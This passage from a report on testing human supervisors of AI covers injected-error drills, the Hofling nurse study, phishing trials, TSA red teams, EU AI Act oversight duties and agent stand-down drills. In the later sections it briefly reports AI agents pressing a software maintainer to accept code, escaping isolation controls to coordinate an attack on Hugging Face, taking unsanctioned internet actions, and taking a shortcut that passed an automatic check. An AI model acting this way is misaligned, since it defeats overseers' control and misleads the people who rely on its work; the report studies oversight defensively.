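| Synthetic failure, which testers invent | Can cover a fault that has not happened yet | May not match the company's other records |
| Known-bad output, a past agent action that proved wrong | Includes faults that reviewers missed | The agent may have changed since |
| Near-miss replay, a faulty request that someone stopped in time | The fault is real and the correct response is known | May be too easy, and the reviewer may remember it |

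Realism is harder to achieve here than at an airport, where a fictional gun has to fit into only one X-ray image. A fictional $300 payment has to fit the supplier register, the delivery log and perhaps months of emails. If the testers invent a supplier without changing the other records, a reviewer who checks those records may spot the test. But changing the real register may mislead colleagues who are using it for real payments. It is safer to give an altered copy to only the reviewer being tested.

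The test can also affect people who aren't being tested. A reviewer who correctly escalates will call the finance manager, who may freeze an account or contact the bank. Someone who knows about the test therefore has to receive these calls, or at least be able to end the test before anyone acts on them. The company must also keep test decisions out of any system that learns from past approvals.

High volumes make it easier to measure individuals. A reviewer who handles 200 requests a day, 1% of them tests, would see 93 tests in about nine weeks, while the doctor would need more than ten years. To get the false-stop rate that airports lack, testers should also insert some requests that they know to be sound, or audit a random sample of the real requests that reviewers stopped.

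### Safeguards for live tests

The most important safeguard is that the error can't cause harm even if the supervisor accepts it. Threat image projection does this well because the weapon exists only on the screen and the screener has to inspect the real bag afterwards. A test payment should go to a dummy account that can't release money. In the email example, the block should take effect only when the doctor presses "send", because an earlier block would reveal the test. The doctor then needs the correct draft back so the patient still gets an answer. If testers would have to retrieve an error after it has left the organization, they should probably use a simulator.

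Errors should not be injected at certain times. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where there is time pressure, where decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and where few other safeguards exist. In a hospital, a manager could secretly schedule drills to avoid emergencies, or doctors could have the power to suspend drills. The results would then describe only calm periods, and supervisors may miss more errors when they are busy. A hospital that bars drills during emergencies needs to test those conditions in a simulator and should not assume that good results from calm periods apply to them.

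Debriefing should follow soon after each drill. Screeners get feedback as soon as they press the button, and Hunter and colleagues want doctors to learn of a missed error immediately. They also want the debriefing to explain that an AI can notice things a doctor would overlook, so that doctors don't start rejecting everything after a drill. A hospital can check whether this works by comparing how often doctors discard sound drafts before and after a drill.

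Nobody should be punished for a single miss. A supervisor who catches 90% of injected errors still has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results and using a large, representative set of threats before judging anyone. TSA was stricter about covert tests. GAO reported in 2003 that screeners who failed one could not do that task again until they completed remedial training, even though TSA regarded the result as only a snapshot. One failure can justify brief retraining if it is inexpensive and carries no stigma, but not a mark on someone's record. Supervisors who fear punishment also have a reason to stop more valid requests, or to warn each other when a test is under way.

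In some settings, no safeguard makes live drills safe enough. Hunter and colleagues rule them out in nuclear command and control because they consider it extremely dangerous for an AI ever to mislead its user there. An officer who believes a false warning might act on it by telephone before the testers could intervene, and a debriefing could not undo the result. The researchers would run such drills only in a dedicated training environment, accepting some loss of realism. For military operators in general, they suggest making exercises long enough to require sustained vigilance. This addresses boredom, but the officers will still know no real missiles are involved.

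## Covert tests with false orders, fake messages and red teams

The covert tests in this section use someone playing a role, in person or by message, such as a doctor with an urgent order or a passenger with a hidden weapon. The supervisor usually knows the rule, and testers want to find out whether the supervisor keeps to it when someone gives a plausible reason for an exception. In tests that use a fictional gun in an X-ray image or a wrong draft in an inbox, nobody urges the supervisor to let it through.

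Suppose the payment reviewer has put the $300 on hold, and a caller claiming to be the finance director says to release it. Company rules forbid releasing a held payment until someone has checked the supplier. The screen is accurate and the rule is clear, so the only difficulty is saying no to a superior.

### An overdose ordered by telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the best-known test of this kind. Charles Hofling and colleagues had a researcher telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He called himself Dr Smith and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug named Astroten. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

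The nurses had several reasons to refuse the order. Hospital rules forbade them to give medication on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and its label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. None of them had met Dr Smith. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient received any.

Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug. The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse.

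Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the test with 18 nurses under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work, and only two prepared to give the overdose.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | Used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Invented for the experiment | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody at hand to ask | Nurses could consult them freely |
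| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Chance is a poor explanation for a difference this large. The 95% confidence interval for the share of nurses who obeyed is about 77% to almost 100% in Hofling's study, and about 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's. But three conditions changed at once, so it's unclear from the comparison which of them mattered. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching material, credits the nurses' being able to discuss the order with others. Knowing the drug could have been just as important, because a nurse who has given Valium many times can see that the dose is dangerous without asking anyone. The familiar name may even have made the nurses more willing to obey, in which case the other two changes had a larger effect than the difference between the studies.

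Interviews after Hofling's experiment suggest that obedience does not fully explain its results. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. In the terms of the payment example, the first group failed at noticing and the second at diagnosing or choosing the rule. A clearer label could help the first group, but the second needs permission to challenge doctors.

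The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. The nurses therefore encountered an unwritten rule to obey these orders far more often than the written rule against them. Retraining them in the written rule would probably achieve little while doctors still became annoyed at nurses who followed it.

All 40 nurses in the two experiments received a dangerous order, so neither experiment gives a false-stop rate.

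Later simulations gave results between the two extremes. Delaloye and colleagues (2020) simulated the resuscitation of a child with 48 hospital teams. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug, and 24 teams followed the order. In an experiment by Violato and colleagues (2022), 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube. Twenty-one never challenged him directly. Students under a higher mental load challenged him more often, which the researchers had not expected. This finding, like the greater caution of drivers who had less time, gives reason to doubt that strain always makes people defer.

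### Fake emails to thousands of employees

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to make the reader click a link, open an attachment or enter a password. Many organisations send their own staff harmless versions and record who falls for them. An extra email costs almost nothing, so researchers can test far more people this way than Hofling could by telephone.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial that researchers at ETH Zurich ran with a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. It randomly assigned a third of the employees to see a short warning above each fake email, a third to see a more detailed warning and a third to see none. It also randomly assigned half of the employees to get a training page if they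 fell for an email.

The second trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses its results for 19,789 employees, who received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly divided them into five groups. Anyone who clicked saw only an error message in the control group, or one of four kinds of training page in the other groups.

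| | ETH Zurich | UC San Diego Health |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Fake emails that employees clicked | 5.7% | about 13% |
| Employees who clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Employees who clicked at least twice | 10% | 26% |
| Effect of the training page | Slightly more clicks | 1.7 percentage points fewer clicks |

The warnings account for much of the difference between the first two figures. Zurich employees who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails.

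Failure rates depend heavily on the email. At UC San Diego Health, they ranged from 1.8% for a message about a password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. A manager who sends a hard email in January and an easy one in June could report a large improvement even if staff learned nothing. Ho and colleagues therefore insist on a control group that receives the same emails but no training.

The finding that 56% of staff clicked at least once is also less alarming than it sounds. If everyone had the same 12.7% chance of clicking on each email, about 66% would click at least once in eight attempts and about 1% would click four times or more. The actual figures were 56% and 3.5%. The larger share of frequent clickers suggests that some employees are more vulnerable than others, but most of those who clicked once or twice may have done so because of the particular email or their circumstances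 that day. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that data on repeated clicks mix lasting vulnerability with real changes in behaviour. Training makes the data even harder to interpret because it goes to people who have already failed.

The score also depends on what counts as a correct response. Employees in the Zurich trial left 94% of the fake emails unclicked but reported only about 9% of them. The company did not record who opened the emails, so the 94% includes some that employees never read. Reporting is better evidence that someone noticed the deception. Like an escalation, it can also protect other people, whereas not clicking protects only the recipient.

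A large organisation can cope with a low reporting rate if the reports come quickly. In the study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of reports arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if a real phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, so the IT department could warn the rest. A payment reviewer usually lacks this protection because nobody else sees the same request.

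Neither trial produced a false-stop rate. Zurich employees also reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the test, and about half of these were harmless. To calculate a rate, the researchers would need to know how many harmless emails the employees received but did not report.

### What the training changed

At UC San Diego Health, trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of failing a test than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). With so many people, even a small benefit is statistically reliable. But if a hospital sent a fairly persuasive email to 1,000 people, training might reduce the number of clicks only from 200 to 183.

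More than half of the sessions on the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who started one and left. Ho and colleagues suspect that learning caused the difference, because employees who finished a page of plain text showed no similar benefit. But those who finished the exercise may have been more conscientious to begin with, since they had to answer every question, whereas those with plain text only had to scroll down and click a button.

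The hospital also required a security course every year. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

In the Zurich trial, training seems to have done harm. Employees in the training half clicked on 3,593 emails, compared with 3,087 in the other half, and 801 of them clicked at least twice, compared with 647. One possible reason is that the training page reassured people. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, though only 151 people completed the questionnaire. The page was optional, so the result is weak evidence about compulsory training.

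Warnings had a much larger effect than any of the training pages. Employees clicked on about 3.6% of the fake emails with a short warning and 3.3% of those with a detailed one, compared with 10% of those without. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails. Some employees may have learned that a warning meant an exercise, so the effect could be smaller in normal use. Even so, a company that wants payment reviewers to resist false requests should probably improve what reviewers see on the screen before giving them more training.

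Ho and colleagues also summarise a later, smaller study by the Zurich researchers, in which training did reduce failures slightly, but no more than emails that only warned staff of consequences if they failed again. The benefit may therefore come mostly from reminding staff that phishing exists.

### Testers at the airport checkpoint

At US airports, red teams pose as passengers and try to get a gun or an imitation bomb past the screeners, in a bag or under their clothes. Two offices of the TSA, the agency responsible for the screening, have carried out such tests. The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the equipment, while Security Operations checked whether screeners followed the procedures.

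The government keeps the official failure rates secret. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), a statement to Congress from the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security, says only that tests at 20 airports exposed failures of people, technology and procedures. The inspector general had reported on those tests in 2017. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* repeats an unnamed source's claim to ABC News that the failure rate was about 80%. WFTV's *Why is the TSA failing so many security tests?* puts the rate in a similar operation two years earlier at 95%.

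The result of a screening test depends on what the testers carry and how well they hide it, much as the result of a phishing test depends on the email. So even if these press figures are right, they don't mean that screeners miss most weapons.

The official record contains more about the quality of the tests themselves. In 2016, GAO reported that TSA had found the results of one covert programme unreliable and probably too favourable. An outside contractor had repeated the testing, and its results indicated that TSA's own role-players had overstated screeners' performance. TSA then redesigned both offices' programmes.

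Security Operations had testers from headquarters and from the airports run the same scenarios to compare the results. GAO analysed about 15,600 of these tests in a 2019 report. In each of three six-month periods, local testers recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than headquarters testers, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit. The results for checked baggage agreed well enough, perhaps because the screeners never see the person who brings the bag.

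GAO's observers found ways screeners could recognise a local test. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said that staff often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. Inspection took more care over secrecy. It told the airport's security director about its tests only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because word would spread.

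This comes close to an experiment on the effect of secrecy, because the scenarios were the same and screeners were more likely to recognise one set of testers. But about 80 local teams also assembled their own bags from parts they bought, and some bags may have been easier to spot. GAO could not say how much of the gap was due to warnings and how much to easier tests.

It also criticises the choice of tests and what happened afterwards. Security Operations chose scenarios largely by professional judgement and did not consult TSA's formal assessments of the most serious threats. The pass rate could therefore be high despite a weakness against the most likely attack.

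Testers also had trouble explaining failures. In 2008, GAO's *Transportation Security* criticised Inspection for not systematically recording the causes. By 2017, Security Operations required a cause for each failure: the screener did not know the procedure, performed it badly, or did not consider it important. GAO found that the guidance for choosing among these causes may have been inadequate. An airport that records the wrong cause may retrain a screener who already knows the procedure.

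Starting in 2015, Inspection submitted nine vulnerabilities from its covert tests to a new TSA process for fixing them. By September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of them, and officials had sometimes taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. The department later added deadlines for the main steps of the process.

### Supervisors of AI agents

Published red-team tests of people who supervise AI are scarce. Such a test would check whether a supervisor follows a precedence rule when someone with apparent authority, or the AI agent itself, asks for an exception. Testers would also need to send some genuine requests. They could let only half of the supervisors consult a colleague and keep everything else the same, to avoid the uncertainty that Rank and Jacobson left.

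An unplanned case is an early example of how a supervisor might respond. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that an agent under evaluation had pressed a human maintainer of a software project to accept code. The maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, refused.

His refusal shows that a person can hold to a decision when an AI agent pushes for another one. It gives no hit rate, though, because nobody had prepared a set of comparable requests or counted how many other maintainers gave in. A maintainer who rejects most code from strangers would also have refused, without judging this code. Since nobody had planned the encounter, nobody could have asked for his consent or arranged a debriefing in advance. Evaluators who let an agent contact outsiders may test those people unintentionally.

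### Deceiving the people under test

Some of Hofling's nurses were distressed to learn that they had been willing to give a patient twice the maximum dose. The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour of the call, which let them explain the deception. According to Simply Psychology, a modern ethics committee would not approve the study without strict conditions.

Phishing tests involve a milder deception but reach many more people. Employees in both trials knew that their employer sometimes sent fake emails, but not when. Neither organisation asked them to consent to the particular tests or debriefed everyone afterwards, and nobody told employees in the control groups who clicked why nothing happened. Lain and colleagues acknowledged that such experiments can waste people's time and create distrust, but judged that the scientific benefit outweighed these harms. Researchers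 are not the best judges of that balance, since they benefit from experiments whose harms fall on employees. But both organisations already ran phishing exercises, so the research probably added little deception.

The evidence on harm is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed the exercises as a chance to learn, but also studies that found stress, fatigue and less confidence in spotting attacks. The interviews were voluntary, so people who resent the tests may have declined to take part. *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) also links poorly run simulations to annoyance and mistrust of the organisation.

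Organisations can avoid blaming staff more easily than they can avoid deceiving them. UC San Diego Health assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, and the company in Zurich promised the researchers not to use the data to assess individuals. This seems right when almost a third of staff can fall for a single well-chosen email. The later Zurich study suggests that threats may work about as well as training, but threats also give people a reason to hide mistakes. Among employees in the first Zurich trial who fell for a fake email and saw no training page, 6% realised what had happened and reported it immediately. An organisation should want that figure to rise, and punishing people who admit their mistakes is unlikely to help.

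False orders from superiors carry a particular risk to trust. The Zurich company had planned a ninth email imitating a fraudulent message in the chief executive's name, the closest equivalent in either trial to Dr Smith's call, but cancelled it after it caused confusion inside the company. Supervisors who know that an order may be a test could start to doubt genuine orders.

The test is supposed to teach some doubt, provided that checking is quick. A reviewer can take a minute to call the finance director back on a number from the company's own directory. A nurse may not have that minute during a resuscitation, so a hospital would do better to stage false orders for such emergencies in a simulator, as Delaloye and colleagues did.

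The main argument for secrecy is that an announced test measures people at their best. Two imperfect comparisons support this. Local airport testers recorded higher detection rates, but the airport tests also used different bags. Of 33 people asked about Dr Smith's order, 31 said they would refuse it, while 21 of the 22 who received it obeyed, but the 33 were different people, mostly students, who answered a questionnaire.

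But this argument only justifies keeping the time and form of a test secret, not hiding that tests take place. More than half of the staff at UC San Diego Health clicked at least once although they all knew about the programme, so tests can still find many failures when people know to expect them. Notice may make people somewhat more careful, but if the programme is permanent, they will be equally careful in a real attack. An employer can therefore ask supervisors to agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests, tell everyone afterwards what happened, including those who passed, and publish results only for the group. The safeguards for injected errors apply here too, above all that a wrong decision must not take effect.

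Testing people in secret is also hard to justify if the results change nothing. TSA made screeners retrain after a failed test, but took months to decide who should deal with weaknesses in the wider screening system. A company should decide who must fix any problems a test reveals, and by when, before it deceives its supervisors.

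## What law and company policy require

The EU AI Act describes what a supervisor of a high-risk AI system must be able to do, but its two main articles on human oversight do not require anyone to test whether supervisors can do it. Article 14 sets out how providers (the companies that develop or sell an AI system) must design it for oversight. Article 26 sets out whom deployers (the organisations that use the system) must put in charge of overseeing it.

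An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but an AI that screens job applicants does. For example, an employer might use such a screening system and have a recruiter review the applicants it recommends rejecting.

### The duties in Articles 14 and 26

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the screening system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The recruiter must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its outputs correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. The recruiter must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier system needs stronger measures. The provider can build the measures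 into the system, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

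Neither article mentions injected faults, hit rates or any other test of supervisors. The closest provision is Article 14's rule for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Even this rule does not require anyone to measure how well the second check works. The check adds much less protection if the second person tends to follow the first, as with the nurse who trusts the AI. A test with known false matches would show whether this happens.

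What a company has to prove under Article 14 can also be disputed. The first paragraph says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which suggests that results matter. The fourth paragraph only lists what supervisors must be "enabled" to do, and for automation bias that means being aware of it. A recruiter can be aware of automation bias and still accept nearly every wrong rejection, much as hospital staff kept clicking on fake emails after their annual security course.

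### New dates and exceptions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

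The Omnibus changed some of the rules around Articles 14 and 26 but not the wording of the articles themselves. The Act previously required companies to ensure that their staff had enough knowledge of AI. Companies must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent supervisors for high-risk systems, so an employer could not use the weaker rule to excuse a recruiter who does not understand the screening system.

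Some systems may be exempt from Article 14 for longer. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. AI products change often, so many will probably lose this exemption quickly. For AI in Annex I products, the European Commission can also limit Article 14 where other EU law gives at least the same protection.

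### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check human oversight in their paper on compliance. An auditor can work through a checklist, as auditors already do for many other products. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which supervisors monitor the AI for a set period, and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should.

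Langer and colleagues give sample checklist items on training, automation bias and the stop button. The table applies these to the recruiter, adds two similar items, and gives a possible test for each.

| Duty | What an auditor could tick | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and detect malfunctions | The recruiter has completed a training course | The share of wrong rejections the recruiter catches, and of correct ones the recruiter overturns |
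| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter has received a warning about it | Whether the recruiter rejects more good applicants after seeing the AI's recommendation |
| Override an output | The screen has an override button | Whether the applicant actually gets an interview |
| Stop the system | The screen has a stop button | How many rejection emails still go out afterwards |
| Have authority and support | The job description mentions authority | Whether the hiring manager accepts the recruiter's objection |

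Checklists are cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass them. It is also hard to make them exhaustive, because an auditor could always add another item, such as a particular skill or a maximum shift length. Experiments give direct evidence, but they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example whether to do so after each AI update or change of staff.

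Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, which would be run when the checklist gives no clear result. But a clear pass is more dangerous than an unclear result. The nurses who saw misleading predictions had the patient's data on the same screen and were free to disagree with the AI, so that set-up could have satisfied much of a checklist. It makes more sense to base the decision to run an experiment on the possible harm.

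The effort a test takes also depends on the question it is meant to answer. If five recruiters each review 20 wrong rejections and 20 correct ones, at five minutes per case, the reviews take about 17 hours in total, plus the work of preparing the cases. If the recruiters catch half of the 100 wrong rejections, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to show that the oversight is failing. Finding out why, or choosing between two designs for the screen, would take a larger study.

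### The case for mandatory trials

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the law should require such experiments. It called for randomised controlled trials, like those used to test phishing training, to be part of the conformity assessment that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale.

The article opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018. The car had a human operator who could take control, but it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. It would have passed a checklist requiring an operator, manual controls and a warning. The article also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

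The author's other two recommendations go further. The Act should acknowledge that effective human oversight may be impossible for some systems, and nobody should deploy a system in its current form if supervisors cannot prevent its biases. Without such a restriction, a provider could run the trial, find that supervisors miss most errors, and sell the system anyway.

A trial before sale is limited because the provider does not yet know who will supervise the system. A hospital's staff may be busier or less experienced than the people in the trial. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems under real conditions with future deployers, which would help. But the deployer would still need to run a small test later, because Article 26 makes it responsible for the competence of the supervisors it chooses.

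Standards could settle part of this dispute. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. When Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025, standards bodies were still developing two relevant texts, the international ISO/IEC 42105 and a "Trustworthiness Framework" from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

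If the European standard accepts training records and a stop button as proof of human oversight, an employer could be presumed to comply with the law even though its recruiters miss most of the AI system's wrong rejections. If the standard requires tests, it will have to specify which faults to include, how many cases are enough and what counts as a pass. Otherwise, a company could meet the requirement by choosing 20 easy cases.

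### Authority on paper

A supervisor who passes a test of skill may still lack the power to act at work. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the belief that supervisors have this power among organisations' mistaken assumptions about oversight. It notes that supervisors may not dare to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right.

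One of its examples is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to adjust school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

A decision can be automated even when a person makes it. From 2017, police officers in Durham used a tool that predicted reoffending to help decide whether to offer suspects a rehabilitation programme. The officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it made decisions alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. That seems prudent, although frequent agreement alone does not prove over-reliance, just as it does not when people approve coding agents' requests.

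A test of authority has to include the recruiter's manager, just as the Halden tests included whole crews. The employer could insert a wrong rejection when the manager wants to finish a hire that day and correcting the error would delay it. The employer could then see whether the recruiter objects and whether the manager listens.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue, like Gaube and colleagues, that supervisors must be able to observe and understand a system before they can intervene effectively. They criticize the companies that build the AI agents they have observed for mostly offering ways to intervene, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, and putting less effort into helping users understand what the agent is doing.

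Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control", as an example of how companies describe oversight. The agent asks for permission before consequential actions, and users can interrupt it. But the ability to interrupt is of little use to someone who can't tell when to do so. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user checking the agents' work would have had to read 7,230 words.

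Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. They want deployers to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest its output, and to give those people time for the work. They also want deployers to make access to an agent's records a condition of buying it. These rules would make Article 26's "authority" and "support" much more concrete. The report makes six recommendations, but none is for companies to test their supervisors, so a company could adopt them all and still not know how many errors its staff miss.

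Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory also shows why such a test should look beyond final answers. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance the result was close enough to pass the automatic check, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A test of supervisors should include a few cases like this, where a wrong method produces output that looks right.

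### Running for 72 hours without AI

Some proposals go beyond what the Act requires. One would test whether an institution could operate for 72 hours without AI, at short notice and under stress. Since the AI is switched off, this tests the people and their procedures.

The proposal's main example is a chemical plant where an AI recommends settings and sorts alarms. The plant first defines when staff must stop relying on the AI, for instance when its data are corrupted or its advice conflicts with what operators can see. It authorizes the operators at the controls to switch the AI off without asking a distant technical team. Then it switches the AI off in a drill, keeping the automatic safety shutdowns on, and measures how long staff need to bring the unit under stable manual control. A plant might set a target of 30 minutes. It would also record errors and the share of staff who have done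 a drill.

In a hypothetical example of such a drill, the staff expect to stabilise the unit within 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer. One junior operator has never run the unit without the AI. The example illustrates what a drill could reveal, but it is not evidence about real plants.

The company that buys supplies using an AI agent might struggle mainly with volume. If the agent prepares 600 payments a day and the staff can prepare only 250 by hand, they will be 1,050 payments behind after three days. The drill would show whether staff know which payments to make first and whether they make more mistakes as the backlog grows.

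The drill is also relevant to Article 26, which requires a hospital that discovers a risk in its AI to suspend it. If the wards cannot work without the AI, managers will be tempted to decide that the risk is not serious enough to require suspension. Similarly, a supervisor's right under Article 14 not to use the system means little if there is no other way to do the job.

However, everyone in the drill knows that the AI is off. A hospital could pass the drill easily and still have nurses who accept misleading predictions when the AI is on. The 72-hour figure also needs a justification for each workplace, because a realistic outage might last an afternoon or several weeks. Where a slow response could injure someone, it is safer to begin in a simulator or with one unit at a time.

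### Ordering agents to stand down

The other proposal tests the AI agents rather than their human supervisors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (November 2026) calls for a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any systems and have stopped all activity. The article recommends that organisations pass this test before giving agents access to their systems, and that they test the agents together as a team.

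The reason for testing a team is that tests of single agents can miss what a group will do, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during a security test. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary products.

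Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes how an internet provider could run such a drill. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued customer update, then withdraws permission halfway through. The testers check whether the queued actions stopped, whether the agent's login details still work, whether any tasks it had passed to other programs also ended, and whether the logs recorded all this. They have to check independently because the agent's own dashboard may be wrong.

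This tests Article 14's stop button much better than confirming that the button exists. It can also show whether the system halts in a safe state. For example, if an agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, someone may pay the supplier twice.

Testers learn little about a supervisor from a stand-down drill, because they decide when to give the order. In real work, someone first has to notice that something is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, whose agent had pressed a software maintainer to accept code, had to do this with no drill script to follow. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That hour does not include the time between the first unsanctioned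 action and its discovery.

The Eurasia Review article combines both proposals for military systems. Operators should be able to withdraw an AI's authority within the time the mission allows, confirm from independent records that it has stopped, and continue essential work without it. To test the supervisor as well, an organisation could start the test by injecting a fault and let the person on duty decide whether to stop the AI.

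Measuring the whole sequence matters because each part can look fast enough alone. Suppose a faulty payment leaves the company's account after 60 seconds. The reviewer needs 35 seconds to notice the fault and press "stop", and the system needs another 40 to cancel the agent's queued actions. Together these steps take 75 seconds, so the payment leaves 15 seconds before the cancellation is complete.

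## What the tests can and cannot show

The table compares ten studies of supervisors on points that affect how well their results apply to ordinary work.

| Study | Who took part | What conflicted or was missing | What fixed the correct response | How common faults were | Did participants know? | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, agent permissions | 113 adults outside the software industry | The task did not mention the extra actions | The researcher's reading of the day's goals | 7 of 18 actions | Knew it was a simulation | Nothing real |
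| Hossain and colleagues, approval screens | 80 volunteers | Some requests looked harmless without their history | The user's restriction | 6 of 12 requests | Knew it was a study | Nothing real |
| Morey, Rayo and Woods, medical AI | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | Some predictions contradicted the patient's data | What later happened to the patient | Researchers chose cases from good to very bad | Knew it was a study | No patient at risk |
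| Recchia and colleagues, AI answers | 106 freelancers | Knowledge of the subject | Known answers | 12 of 48 questions | Knew the AI was sometimes wrong | A bonus, for some |
| Pritchett and Fleming, flight simulator | Airline pilots | TCAS and the controller could disagree | The precedence rule, with a safety exception | Several encounters in one session | Knew it was a simulator | No aircraft at risk |
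| Lois and colleagues, Halden simulator | 14 control-room crews | Radiation readings | The researchers' time limits | An accident in every run | Knew it was a simulator | No reactor at risk |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, radar | Pilots on ordinary flights | Often unknown, as radar omits the controller's orders | The TCAS advisory | About one in 7,000 flight hours | No test took place | Lives |
| Buser and colleagues, airport screening | 728 screeners | Nothing, but the image contained a fictional weapon | The software | 2.9% of bags | Knew of the programme | Retraining, at some airports |
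| Hofling and colleagues, telephone order | 22 nurses | A doctor's order broke hospital rules | The hospital rules | Every call | No | A patient's health, as far as they knew |
| Ho and colleagues, fake emails | 19,789 hospital staff | The apparent sender was not the real one | The testers | One fake email a month | Knew of the programme | No effect on employment |

Faults were far more common in the laboratory and simulator studies than they usually are at work. The radar, airport and email data have more realistic fault rates, but none of them include enough detail to explain why a particular person made a mistake. A company that wants both realistic fault rates and explanations for mistakes will probably have to run more than one kind of test.

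### Rare faults

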